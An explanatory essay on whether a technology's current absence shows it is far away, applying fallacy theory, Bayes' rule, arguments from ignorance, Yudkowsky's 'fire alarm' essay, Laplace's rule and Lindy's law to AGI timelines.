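# Does "it is not there yet" show that a technology is far away?

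## What the objection says and what it leaves out

People often argue that a new technology must be a long way off because it does not exist yet, or because the existing versions fail at something important. This argument comes up in debates about fusion power, quantum computers, driverless cars and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. It is called "the objection" here because people mostly raise it against somebody else's prediction. The objection was correct for fusion power stations in 1960 but incorrect for aeroplanes in 1902.

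In 1901, after a poor season with his gliders, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that "man would not fly for fifty years". They flew in December 1903. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has complained that people worried about AI fail to distinguish recent advances in one part of the field from "the enormity and complexity of building sentient volitional intelligence". *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes him in its survey of such views, along with the blunter claim that machines far more capable than any human are "hundreds, if not thousands, of years away".

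### The argument written out

Without its trimmings, the objection has one premise and a conclusion:

1. The technology does not exist now.
2. Therefore it is far away.

The argument that a technology is far away because it is not there yet is deductively invalid, since its premise can be true while its conclusion is false. Nobody had flown a powered aeroplane by 16 December 1803 or by 16 December 1903, but on the second date the first flight was one day away. Every technology that now exists provides the same kind of counterexample, because each had a last day on which it did not exist. Adding the premise "whatever does not exist now is far away" would make the argument valid, but the aeroplane example shows that this premise is false.

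However, nearly all reasoning about the future is invalid in this strict sense, including good reasoning, so invalidity alone is a weak criticism. An inductive argument only has to make its conclusion more probable, and it can do that strongly or weakly. Calling an argument a fallacy is a further criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fallacies* starts from the working definition that a fallacy is an argument that "seems to be better than it really is". An older textbook definition, an argument that seems valid but is not, is too broad because it covers good inductive arguments as well as bad ones.

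Two later accounts in the same entry are more useful here. Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, who wrote a textbook on everyday reasoning, require premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it. An argument can therefore fail because its premise gives too little support or none at all. Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford treat an argument's strength as a probability that depends on what someone believed beforehand, the evidence and the rival hypotheses. On their account, two arguments of the same form can differ greatly in strength, and only the weak ones are fallacies.

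The bare objection does badly by either standard. A technology does not exist today whether it will arrive next year or in 2126, so the premise cannot help anyone choose between those dates. Because the premise is irrelevant to the conclusion, "fallacy" is a fair word for the argument. It probably appeals to people partly because its conclusion is often true. Many things that do not exist are far away, for reasons that the premise does not mention.

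John Stuart Mill (1843) described a version of this mistake in the chapter *Fallacies Of Generalization* in *A System of Logic*. He summed up a whole family of "common-sense" maxims as "Whatsoever has never been, will never be." His examples include the belief of Aristotle's time that society could not prosper without slavery. Mill argued that if nobody has observed a thing, this proves only that the conditions for it have not yet occurred. The objection is more modest than the maxims Mill criticized, because it concludes "not for a long time" rather than "never". But it relies on the same evidence, and the fact that something hasn't happened yet doesn't show how long it will take any more than it shows that it is impossible.

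Mill did allow a better kind of inference. When observations form a graded series with some regularity, a person may reasonably presume something about the next terms. He made the same criticism of the optimists of his day, who had noticed that society was progressing and took progress for a law. He pointed out that a trend summarises the effects of many causes, and that it supports conclusions about cases close to those already observed, not about the distant future. An argument that a technology will arrive soon because recent progress has been made needs a further premise, just as the objection does.

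### What would repair it

Few people who raise the objection mean the bare version. Wright had disappointing gliders behind him, and Brooks had in mind abilities that AI lacked. A charitable listener supplies the missing premise without noticing, which is another reason why the argument sounds better than it is. There are four main candidates:

- An advance sign is missing: if the technology were near, something else would probably be visible by now, and it is not.
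- Long effort has failed: capable people have tried for years without success, so the problem is probably hard enough to hold out for many more.
- A needed ability or idea is missing: the technology requires something that nobody yet knows how to supply, and supplying it will take a long time.
- The remaining gap is large compared with the speed of progress: at any likely rate of improvement, closing it will take many years.

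Any of these four premises would make the technology's absence relevant to when it will arrive. None of them is true of every technology, so the repaired objection may be strong against one forecast and weak against another. The philosopher Douglas Walton, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, treated many supposed fallacies as patterns of argument that people use sometimes fairly and sometimes not. Each pattern has critical questions that decide whether a particular use is fair. For an appeal to expertise, one such question is whether the person really is an expert. For the objection, the obvious question is which premise the speaker has in mind and what evidence supports it.

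### Four meanings of "far away"

The conclusion that a technology is "far away" can mean several things. Distance ordinarily means calendar time, the number of years until the technology arrives. But people also use the word for effort, the labour, money and computing power that the work still requires. It can also mean the number of missing ideas, or the difference between today's score on a measure and the score that would count as success.

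The amount of work left does not by itself determine how long it will take. A house that needs another 10,000 hours of work is about a year away with five full-time builders and about three months away with twenty. A field that is missing a single idea might wait fifty years for it, or someone might think of it next week.

Arguments about AGI can confuse distance in capability with distance in time. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed measuring progress towards AGI by testing AI systems on ten domains of human cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception, with a well-educated adult as the standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, reports scores of 27% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 57% for its successor GPT-5. Suppose someone had argued in 2025 that GPT-5 was only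 57% of the way to AGI, and that AGI was therefore still a long way off. The premise is about a gap of 43 percentage points, but the conclusion is about a number of years. Logicians call this equivocation, where an expression changes its meaning partway through an argument and the repeated wording hides the change.

An enthusiast could also have misused the same scores by extrapolating from them. The score rose thirty points in the 29 months between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and a straight line through the two scores reaches 100% early in 2029. This calculation at least includes a rate, but it assumes that the remaining points will come as fast as the earlier ones did. Sarma and colleagues note that the low scores included critical deficits in foundational areas such as long-term memory. The line might be a fairly good guide if fixing those deficits took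 only more of the same work, but not if it took a new idea.

### Whether AGI already exists

For most technologies the first premise is the safe part of the objection. Nobody thinks that fusion power stations already supply the grid. With AGI people dispute even this, and much of the dispute turns on what the term means. Sarma and colleagues collect the definitions in use, of which these are the most common or the most distinct:

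| Definition | What a system has to do |
|---|---|
| Economic task completion | Do most economically valuable work at human level or better |
| High-level machine intelligence | Do most human professions as well as a typical person |
| Top-expert dominance | Equal or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Cognitive equivalence | Match a well-educated adult across the main domains of cognition |
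| Autonomous goal-pursuit | Form and pursue complex goals without people specifying the methods |
| Transformative AI | Change the economy or society as much as the Industrial Revolution did |

The forecast date depends heavily on which target is chosen. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those targets sound nearly the same, but the dates are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when its effects on society become visible. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

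The best-known case that AGI is already here is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in February 2026. It answers yes for current large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Chen, Belkin and colleagues start from a definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. As Erika Johnson explains in the University of California's account of the article, they look for breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within each. They do not require perfection or mastery of everything, since no person has either, and they do not require a mind that works like a human one.

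Chen and colleagues then set out three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, which Alan Turing's imitation game tests. In March 2025, another group at UC San Diego found that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans. The second, expert level includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest level is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues held that the leading models had already met the first two levels, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

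Others have made the claim more loosely. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that some current models have reached a kind of AGI. Her evidence was that Anthropic's model Claude writes code about as well as the company's top engineers. That is impressive, but it covers only one profession. The paper adds that many definitions of AGI come from the companies that sell the models, which makes agreement on a definition less likely.

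Critics of the *Nature* article have attacked it from two sides. Some deny that good performance shows intelligence at all. In the discussion beneath Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin revived an old counterexample: a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues similarly that the known mechanism by which language models generate text explains their behaviour, so there is no need to assume that they understand anything. These arguments may be right about minds, but they hardly affect a forecast of what machines will be able to do, because a look-up table that did the full range of human intellectual work would fulfil that forecast even if it had no intelligence.

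The other complaint is that the definition of AGI has changed, which bears directly on the first premise. Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, contends that the argument depends on redefining what AGI has historically meant. *Turing cycles* (2026) likewise identifies a slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do and then dismiss bodily skills as a human-centred bias. Chen and colleagues also grant that present models do not form independent goals, but reply that intelligence does not require it. Their own description therefore implies that AGI has not been achieved under the goal-pursuit definition in the table.

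So the first premise is true on some definitions of AGI and contestable on others. An objector may pick a demanding definition, but the evidence that AGI is distant must then concern the same definition. An objector who calls AGI absent because no machine forms its own goals cannot then call it distant because the full automation of labour would take a century. Agreeing on a definition would not settle the question of timing either. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about it.

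### "Far away" and "no need to prepare"

The objection often comes with a second claim, that nobody needs to act yet because the technology is far away. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answers this with a story in which radio signals and telescopes reveal a spaceship, and everyone knows that aliens will land in thirty years. Nobody would take that as a reason to do nothing for the first twenty-nine. In Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), as TIME's profile *Stuart Russell* retells it, the aliens get the automatic reply "Humanity is currently out of office" after emailing that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years.

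The arrival date matters here only relative to how long preparation takes. If the landing is *T* years off and getting ready takes *P* years, work has to begin within *T* − *P* years. For example, if the landing is thirty years off and preparation takes twenty-five, work has to begin within five years. Uncertainty about *T* shrinks that margin further if being late does much more harm than being early. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy apply the point to AI. They argue that making very capable systems safe may take longer than building them, so there may be no time to spare even if such systems are a long way off. Planners also don't need to agree on the odds before they start. Sarma and colleagues note that military planners argue about how likely a given crisis is, but don't put off preparing for it until they agree.

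A better argument for waiting depends on whether anyone knows what the technology will look like, not on how many years away it is. Michael Littman, a computer scientist, said in a 2015 interview that proposing specific safety mechanisms for AGI was like trying to "engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". Early work may be useless without that basic idea, even if the technology is only five years away, but useful work can start decades ahead if the design is already clear. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that safety researchers had published a good deal without waiting for superintelligence, and that the comparison fails because AI systems are already in use.

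## When a missing sign is evidence of distance

A better argument than "it is not there yet" is "if it were close, we would be seeing X by now, and we aren't". How good this argument is depends on X. A fusion power station that will supply the grid three years from now must already have a site, a licence and a half-built reactor, so anyone who finds no construction under way can be fairly sure that no such station is coming that soon. It is much harder to say what should be visible three years before somebody has a new idea. A little probability theory can quantify the difference.

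### Why absence alone changes nothing

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a person should revise a probability after learning something. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 30% is the same as odds of 3 to 7. The rule is then a single multiplication:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

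The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

The premise of the bare objection, that the technology does not exist yet, has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. The probability that a technology does not exist today is 1 whether it will arrive in 2028, in 2090, or on any other future date.

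The technology's absence does rule out every arrival date in the past. Suppose that in 2020 someone gave it a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2025, a 20% chance of arriving between 2026 and 2035, and a 70% chance of arriving later or never. When 2025 ends without it, the first 10% disappears and the other two figures grow in proportion, to 22% and 78%. The odds between them were 2 to 7 before and are 2 to 7 now. (A long run of failed attempts can be richer evidence than this, because it also bears on how hard the problem is.)

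### A sign that ought to be visible

A missing advance sign is different, because the sign is more likely to be missing if the technology is far away than if it is near. Suppose someone gives a technology a 30% chance of being "near", meaning that it will arrive within five years, and otherwise considers it "far". Suppose also that a far technology never shows the sign this early.

Suppose a technology has a 30% chance of arriving within five years, which is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose also that a technology this near would show a particular sign with probability 0.9, and that a more distant one would never show it. The sign would then be absent with probability 0.1 if the technology is near and probability 1 if it is far, so the likelihood ratio of the absence is 0.1. Observing the absence lowers the odds to 0.3 to 7 and the probability of arrival within five years to about 4%. But if a near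 technology would show the sign with a probability of only 0.2, the ratio is 0.8, the odds become 2.4 to 7, and the probability falls only to about 26%.

Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 100 technologies in this position, 30 are near and 70 are far. Of the near ones, 27 show the reliable sign, which leaves 3 near technologies among the 73 that don't show it. Only 6 of the near ones show the unreliable sign, which leaves 24 near technologies among the 94 that don't show it.

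The starting probability matters as well:

| Chance that a near technology shows the sign | Probability of "near" without the sign, starting from 30% | Starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 65% |

Two people can therefore agree on how much a missing sign should count and still disagree about the forecast. To change the mind of somebody who starts at 70%, an objector needs a very reliable sign. Some popular measures are not reliable at all. For example, the largest number that a quantum computer has factored may stay tiny until useful machines are close.

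Usually, some far technologies show the sign too. Suppose half of them do, and near ones still show it with probability 0.9. Missing the sign then lowers the probability that the technology is near from 30% to about 8%, nearly as low as when far technologies never show it, but finding the sign raises it only to about 44%. This is common when the sign is an ability that a technology must have but that is not enough by itself, so its absence is strong evidence of distance even though its presence is weak evidence of nearness.

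Still, a missing sign can be weak evidence that a technology is far away. In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) derives the general rule that if finding something would make a claim more probable, then looking for it and not finding it must make the claim less probable. Conversely, if not finding it would make the claim less probable, then finding it must make the claim more probable. So an objector who cites the absence of X as a reason to think AGI is far away, and then gives X no weight when it appears, has made a mistake on one of the two occasions.

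### Arguments from ignorance

People reason from missing evidence all the time and often do it well. If several careful trials of a drug find no side effects, it is sensible to conclude that the drug is probably safe. Even so, logicians since John Locke have usually listed this kind of reasoning as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. The textbook example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't."

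As Stephens summarises Douglas Walton, an argument from missing evidence works if the speaker can truthfully add the unstated premise "if it were true, I would have evidence of it", and fails if the speaker would have no evidence either way. One of Walton's examples is a traveller who wants to know whether the 13:00 train from London to Newcastle stops at Hatfield. Hatfield is not on the timetable, and since timetables list every stop, the traveller can conclude that the train does not stop there.

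Most records are less complete than a timetable. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, give the example of a staff picnic whose organiser reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". This shows that Smith is coming if everyone has replied, is no evidence if nobody has, and is stronger evidence the more people have replied. Published research on a valuable technology is also incomplete, because companies and governments keep some of their results back. An outsider who finds no sign of progress in the journals has therefore seen only some of the results.

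Stephens adds two conditions. First, somebody must have looked for the sign. A person who never checked the snow for bear tracks learns nothing about bears from not having seen tracks. Second, background knowledge matters. If a friend at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, clean snow is no evidence that the bears stayed away. Likewise, if a laboratory would hide the sign, not seeing it is no evidence that the laboratory doesn't have it.

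The philosopher Elliott Sober applied this kind of reasoning to fossils. A fossil intermediate in form between two living species supports the view that they share an ancestor. Not finding one counts against that view, but how much depends on how well the ground preserves fossils and how thoroughly people have searched. If the two species share an ancestor but there was only one chance in a thousand that anyone would have found an intermediate by now, and unrelated species leave none, the likelihood ratio is 0.999, so the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is strictly false but very nearly true in this case.

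Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, first applied their probabilistic account of fallacies to this kind of argument and concluded that the textbook examples are merely weak. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, explain the ghost argument by saying that ghosts are improbable to begin with and that nobody has a test that would be likely to detect one. They call the probability that a test would detect something that is there the test's sensitivity. For a drug trial, it is the probability that a toxic drug would show toxic effects, and for an advance sign, it is the 0.9 or 0.2 in the example above. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extended the account to circular arguments and slippery slopes.

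Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir also tested whether ordinary people draw these distinctions. They gave 72 undergraduates at Cardiff University short arguments on four topics, each based on a record: a catalogue for whether a book was on a library shelf, medical notes for whether a hospital had carried out a routine procedure, a newspaper archive for whether two countries had a secret treaty, and a timetable for whether a train stopped at a station. Each argument had four possible forms: the record either stated something or did not state it, and the conclusion was either that the thing was so or that it was not. Each student saw one form of the argument on each topic and rated it from 0 to 10.

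The students rated positive evidence higher than missing evidence on every topic, but their ratings for missing evidence varied a good deal with the subject. They gave an average of 6.16 to the argument that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not say it was absent. That argument has the same form as the one about ghosts. In a companion experiment with 73 students and staff, Hahn and colleagues varied the source of the evidence. A reliable source raised the average rating from 3.21 to 5.58, while switching from a negative argument to a positive one raised it only from 4.27 to 4.53.

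These ratings show what people find convincing, which is not always what should convince them. Still, they fit the view that "you are arguing from ignorance" is a poor reply to an objector. It is better to ask how likely the sign would be to appear if the technology were near.

### "There's No Fire Alarm"

The best-known answer to that question for AGI is pessimistic. It comes from "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence," a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity. He was replying to people who wanted to put off work on AI safety until some event showed that AGI was close.

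The title refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. When students sat in groups of three, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

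Yudkowsky attributes this to people's fear of looking foolish. Most fire alarms are false, so hearing one is a worse reason to believe in a fire than seeing smoke. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expected there to be evidence that AGI was near, but never a signal that would let people act on it without embarrassment.

His reasons for thinking that AGI would look distant until very late concern how experts judge distance:

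- They ask themselves whether they can see how to build it. The answer is "no" fifty years before the event, and it is usually still "no" two years before. (Yudkowsky's historical examples are Wilbur Wright on flight and Enrico Fermi on nuclear energy.)
- The arrival date depends on what the best-informed people in the world know, while each expert knows only what that expert knows. An outsider to the leading project may be missing the very ideas that matter.
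- Their work feels difficult. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field of neural networks could barely do five years earlier. But nobody pays leading researchers to do last decade's easy work, so their own work will always feel hard.
- They see every day how stupid their systems are. That impression might fade only when the systems were close to AGI already.

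In terms of Bayes' rule, Yudkowsky's claim is that these impressions are almost as probable when AGI is near as when it is far. Their likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so an expert who reports them tells the listener very little about when AGI will arrive.

Yudkowsky also doubted that confident sceptics had worked out any model of future progress. At a conference, he listened to a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident could not be done in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. They suggested a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve by common sense. The best result at the time was between 50 and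 60%, and within a few months another paper reported about 70%. Yudkowsky's point was that people who know what will be impossible in ten years should find the two-year question easy.

The last step is the claim that no agreed sign will ever come. Yudkowsky argued that the first impressive tasks machines manage will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about AI, but also that a machine could play superb chess without being able to do much else. After any later success, somebody can argue that the task was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky was more impressed by AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, because its methods seemed more general. But he admitted that neither he nor anyone else knew whether a victory at Go comes ten years before AGI.

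Events so far support this last claim. He imagined sceptics, late in AI's development, pointing out that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation. Machines now converse well enough to pass for human in Turing's imitation game, and Chen and colleagues still disagree with their critics about whether AGI is decades away or already here.

### If it always looks distant

If, as Yudkowsky argues, a technology looks distant both when it is near and when it is far, then its looking distant is not evidence of either. Someone who started at 30% and let the experts' doubts lower their estimate to 4% should go back to 30%, but the argument gives them no reason to go up to 60%. Yudkowsky accepts this. He notes that sixty years ago people were also predicting AGI in fifty years, and that a prediction of "fifty years" may well turn out to be true. His essay is a good argument against being confident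 that AGI is far away, but a person who expects it soon needs some other reason.

The likelihood ratio is also probably not quite as close to 1 as Yudkowsky suggests. To estimate how often near technologies look distant to experts, one would need a fair sample of technologies shortly before they arrived. Two famous cases are not a fair sample, since people remember them because the experts were so wrong. Suppose that experts see 60% of near technologies as distant, and 95% of far ones. Their doubts would then lower the probability that a technology is near from 30% to about 21%, a much smaller drop than most sceptics would claim. The ratio also depends on which experts have the doubts. By Yudkowsky's own account, Fermi could see how to achieve a chain reaction some months before he succeeded, so doubts inside the leading project are better evidence than doubts outside it.

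A technology can look distant just before it arrives, even to someone who has judged the evidence correctly. Someone who throws a twenty-sided die until it lands on 1 should expect to need twenty throws on average, and should still expect to need twenty more just before the throw that succeeds. Yet each throw has a 5% chance of landing on 1. If breakthroughs arrive in this way, an expert who said "probably decades" two years before one may have judged the evidence well. The mistake would be to conclude from a correct average that the breakthrough was certain not to come sooner.

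The panel's silence is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky claimed. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who agreed with the essay's main conclusion, thought the question was unfair. To answer it, a panellist had to search through many unimpressive feats for the least impressive one, in public, while Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind sat in the audience, able to set his staff to work on whatever the panel named. A long-range forecast also doesn't always depend on a short-range one. A researcher who believes that AGI needs an approach nobody has started on could be confident about the next ten years while having no idea what present methods will do in the next two. But the researcher would need a good argument about the missing approach to justify that confidence, and the panel had not given one.

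Grace (2021) disputed the comparison with fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting among unconcerned actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was ringing. Grace thinks societies usually respond to danger as evidence accumulates, discussion grows and a few people accept the embarrassment of speaking first. Fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it. If that is right, the lack of a single sign that everybody accepts matters less than Yudkowsky thought. It matters even less for a forecast, because one person can apply Bayes' rule to a disputed sign without waiting for others to agree.

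### Always answering "not this year"

Sceptics about a technology often point out that people have been predicting it for decades and that the sceptics have been right every year. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, explained what is wrong with this kind of record in "Heuristics That Almost Always Work" (2022). He describes a security guard in a shop that almost never gets robbed. Whenever the guard hears a noise, he assumes it is the wind. He is right 99.9% of the time, but he is no more useful to the owner than a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it.

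Suppose a technology arrives in the thirtieth year after people start asking about it. A forecaster who answers "not this year" every year is right 29 times out of 30, or 97% of the time. But the forecaster would give that answer in any year, including the year the technology arrives, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and carries no information.

A second forecaster gives a warning in the thirtieth year, but also gave false warnings in three earlier years. This forecaster is right in only 27 of the 30 years, so counting right answers ranks the first forecaster higher, even though the first is useless. One in four of the second forecaster's warnings was correct, while the technology arrived in only one year of the thirty, and it never arrived in a year without a warning.

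Alexander's greater worry was that such forecasters can produce a false consensus. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a technology is near, then consults three experts who all say it is far away. If each opinion were independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of one half, the three together would divide the odds by eight and lower the probability to about 5%. But if all three experts answer "far away" to every question of this kind, their combined likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability should stay at 30%.

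Mowshowitz defended the rock in a reply, *Rock is Strong*. A guard who thought every noise had a 50% chance of being a robber would benefit greatly from a reminder that robberies are rare, but would still ignore it on hearing someone shout "Stop! Thief!" The rule is useful as a starting probability and does harm only when people mistake it for new evidence.

He also denied Alexander's suggestion that a futurist who always answers no would score best if forecasts were scored properly. He is right under the logarithmic score, a common method that gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. He is only barely right under the other common method, the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors. Over the thirty years in the example, a forecaster who gives 0% every year has a total error of 1.00, compared with 0.97 for one who sensibly gives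 1 in 30 every year.

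## What years without success show

People who raise the objection often have a long history of failure in mind. Researchers have worked on fusion power since the 1950s and on AI since 1956, and these people argue that somebody would have solved either problem long ago if it were easy. This argument is better than "it is not there yet" because decades of failure are more probable when a problem is hard than when it is easy, so their likelihood ratio is not 1.

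How much past failures count, and whether they suggest that success is near or far away, depends on the situation. Someone who has waited twenty minutes for a bus that runs every half-hour can expect it soon, but a job applicant who has heard nothing for twenty months will probably never get a reply. The difference is in the hazard rate, which is the chance that something arrives in the next period, given that it has not arrived yet. The hazard rate rises during the wait for the bus and falls during the wait for the reply.

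### Rates that stay constant, fall or rise

Suppose we know that a technology has a 5% chance of arriving each year. Earlier failures then make no difference, as with the twenty-sided die. After seventy years of failure, the chance is still 5% for the next year and about 40% for the next ten. Those seventy years are no reason to think that the technology won't arrive soon, or that it is due.

For an unsolved problem, though, nobody knows the rate. Suppose the problem is either easy, with a 10% chance of success each year, or hard, with a 1% chance, and the two seem equally likely at the start. The chance of success in the first year is the average, 5.5%. An easy problem would still be unsolved after ten years 35% of the time, and a hard one 90% of the time. So after ten years without success, the probability that the problem is easy drops from 50% to 28%, and the chance of success in the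 next year drops to 3.5%. After seventy years, that chance is 1.0%. It can't fall below 1%, the rate for a hard problem. A sceptic who gives a lower figure would need a reason to think the problem could be even harder.

A long period without success can also raise the chance of success soon. Suppose a crew is digging a tunnel and knows that the job will take between 50 and 100 weeks, with every length in that range equally likely. After 50 weeks, the chance of breaking through in the next ten is 20%, because those ten weeks are a fifth of the remaining range. If the crew is still digging after 80 weeks, only 20 weeks of the range remain, so the chance for the next ten is 50%, and after 90 weeks it is 100%.

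This works only because the crew knows roughly how much digging the job will take. Suppose they know only that it will take between 1 and 10,000 weeks, and that it is as likely to take 1 to 10 weeks as 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 10,000. Then the chance of breaking through in the next ten weeks falls from 3.4% after 50 weeks of digging to 2.4% after 80. The crew gets closer to the other side every week, but the lack of a breakthrough shows the hill is probably thicker than they had hoped.

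The amount of work already done is a good reason to think success is near when somebody has a decent estimate of the total work, as an engineer does when building the tenth reactor of a familiar design. A researcher looking for a new idea usually has no such estimate, and in that case a long failure is normally a reason to expect a longer wait.

### Laplace's rule

How discouraging years without success should be depends on what the researcher believed at the start. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the answer for someone who starts with no idea of the success rate. He imagined drawing balls from an urn that holds an unknown mixture of black and white, putting each ball back after looking at it. He then calculated the chance that the next ball is black if the first *n* are all white.

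Laplace assumed that, before the first draw, every rate of success *p* between 0 and 1 is equally probable. The rest takes three steps:

1. If the rate is *p*, the chance that *n* attempts in a row all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging this over every value of *p* from 0 to 1 gives 1/(*n* + 1).
2. By the same reasoning, the chance that *n* + 1 attempts in a row all fail is 1/(*n* + 2).
3. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next attempt fails, given that *n* have failed already. This is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2).

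If each year counts as one attempt, the chance of success in the next year is 8.3% after 10 years of failure and 1.4% after 70. By the same method, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) after *n* years of failure. After 70 years of failure, that is 12% for the next ten years and 50% for the next 71.

Laplace's rule supports a moderate version of the objection. After seventy years of failure, success is improbable in the next year and fairly improbable within ten years, but a one-in-eight chance within ten years is much too large to call the technology safely distant.

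The estimate can fall even if the problem is not getting harder. Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that a radioactive atom of an unknown type has the same chance of decaying every second, however long somebody watches it. The longer it goes without decaying, the more confident the observer becomes that it is a slow-decaying type. If the observer already has good evidence about the type, a long wait changes the estimate very little. Similarly, a field's record of failure matters most to people who know nothing else about the problem.

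### A letter in a desk

Researchers sometimes work through a list of possible solutions, such as candidate materials for a battery, crossing off each one that fails. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) uses a missing letter to illustrate a feature of such searches that many people find confusing. There is an 80% chance that an assistant put the letter in one of a desk's eight drawers, each equally likely, and a 20% chance that it is somewhere else. The owner opens the drawers one by one and finds them empty.

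The easiest way to solve this is to imagine ten equally likely places, eight of them drawers and two elsewhere. Each empty drawer rules out one place, so after seven empty drawers, three places are left, and only one of them is a drawer.

| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the next drawer | Chance that it is in the desk at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 11% | 78% |
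| 4 | 17% | 67% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. At the start, there was a 10% chance that the letter was in the eighth drawer and a 20% chance that it was outside the desk. Once the other seven drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that it is in the eighth is 10/(10 + 20), or 33%.

Falk and her colleagues gave this puzzle, and a matching one about a late-night bus, to 61 university and high-school students. Nobody got the numbers right, and only 12 saw that the chance of success at the next step rises while the chance for the whole search falls. In most of the wrong answers, one of the figures stayed fixed. Some students said the letter had an 80% chance of being in the desk however many drawers were empty, and others gave every new drawer the same 10%. When the researchers redrew the puzzle as a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, 18 of 54 students solved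 it, but none of the 54 then solved the bus problem.

If chemists have ruled out seven of eight promising materials, the eighth is now more likely to work, but the whole programme is also more likely to fail. An optimist may cite the first fact and a pessimist the second, but neither fact refutes the other. If the eighth material fails too, the technology has to wait for an idea that was not on the list.

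The fact that sensible people are still paying for a search also doesn't show that success is close. In *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, Benkert and Letina (2024) model a researcher who chooses each period which of several projects to fund, when at most one can succeed. They show that if the search is worth starting, the best policy is to continue until it succeeds, even though it may never do so.

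### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is closely related to Laplace's rule but easier to remember. Under this law, something of unknown lifetime has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after an anecdote about comedians' careers. Books are a common example: one that has been in print for forty years can be expected to stay in print for another forty. Likewise, if people have tried and failed to develop a technology for seventy years, there is an even chance under the law that they will fail for seventy more.

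The full version gives a probability for any length of time. If something has lasted *t* years so far, then:

*P*(it lasts at least *s* more years) = *t*/(*t* + *s*)

The astrophysicist Richard Gott published one way of deriving this in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Suppose the present is a random moment in the thing's total lifetime, so the fraction of the lifetime already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The thing will last at least *s* more years if its total lifetime is at least *t* + *s*, which means the fraction already passed is at most *t*/(*t* + *s*). Because every fraction is equally likely, the probability of this is also *t*/(*t* + *s*).

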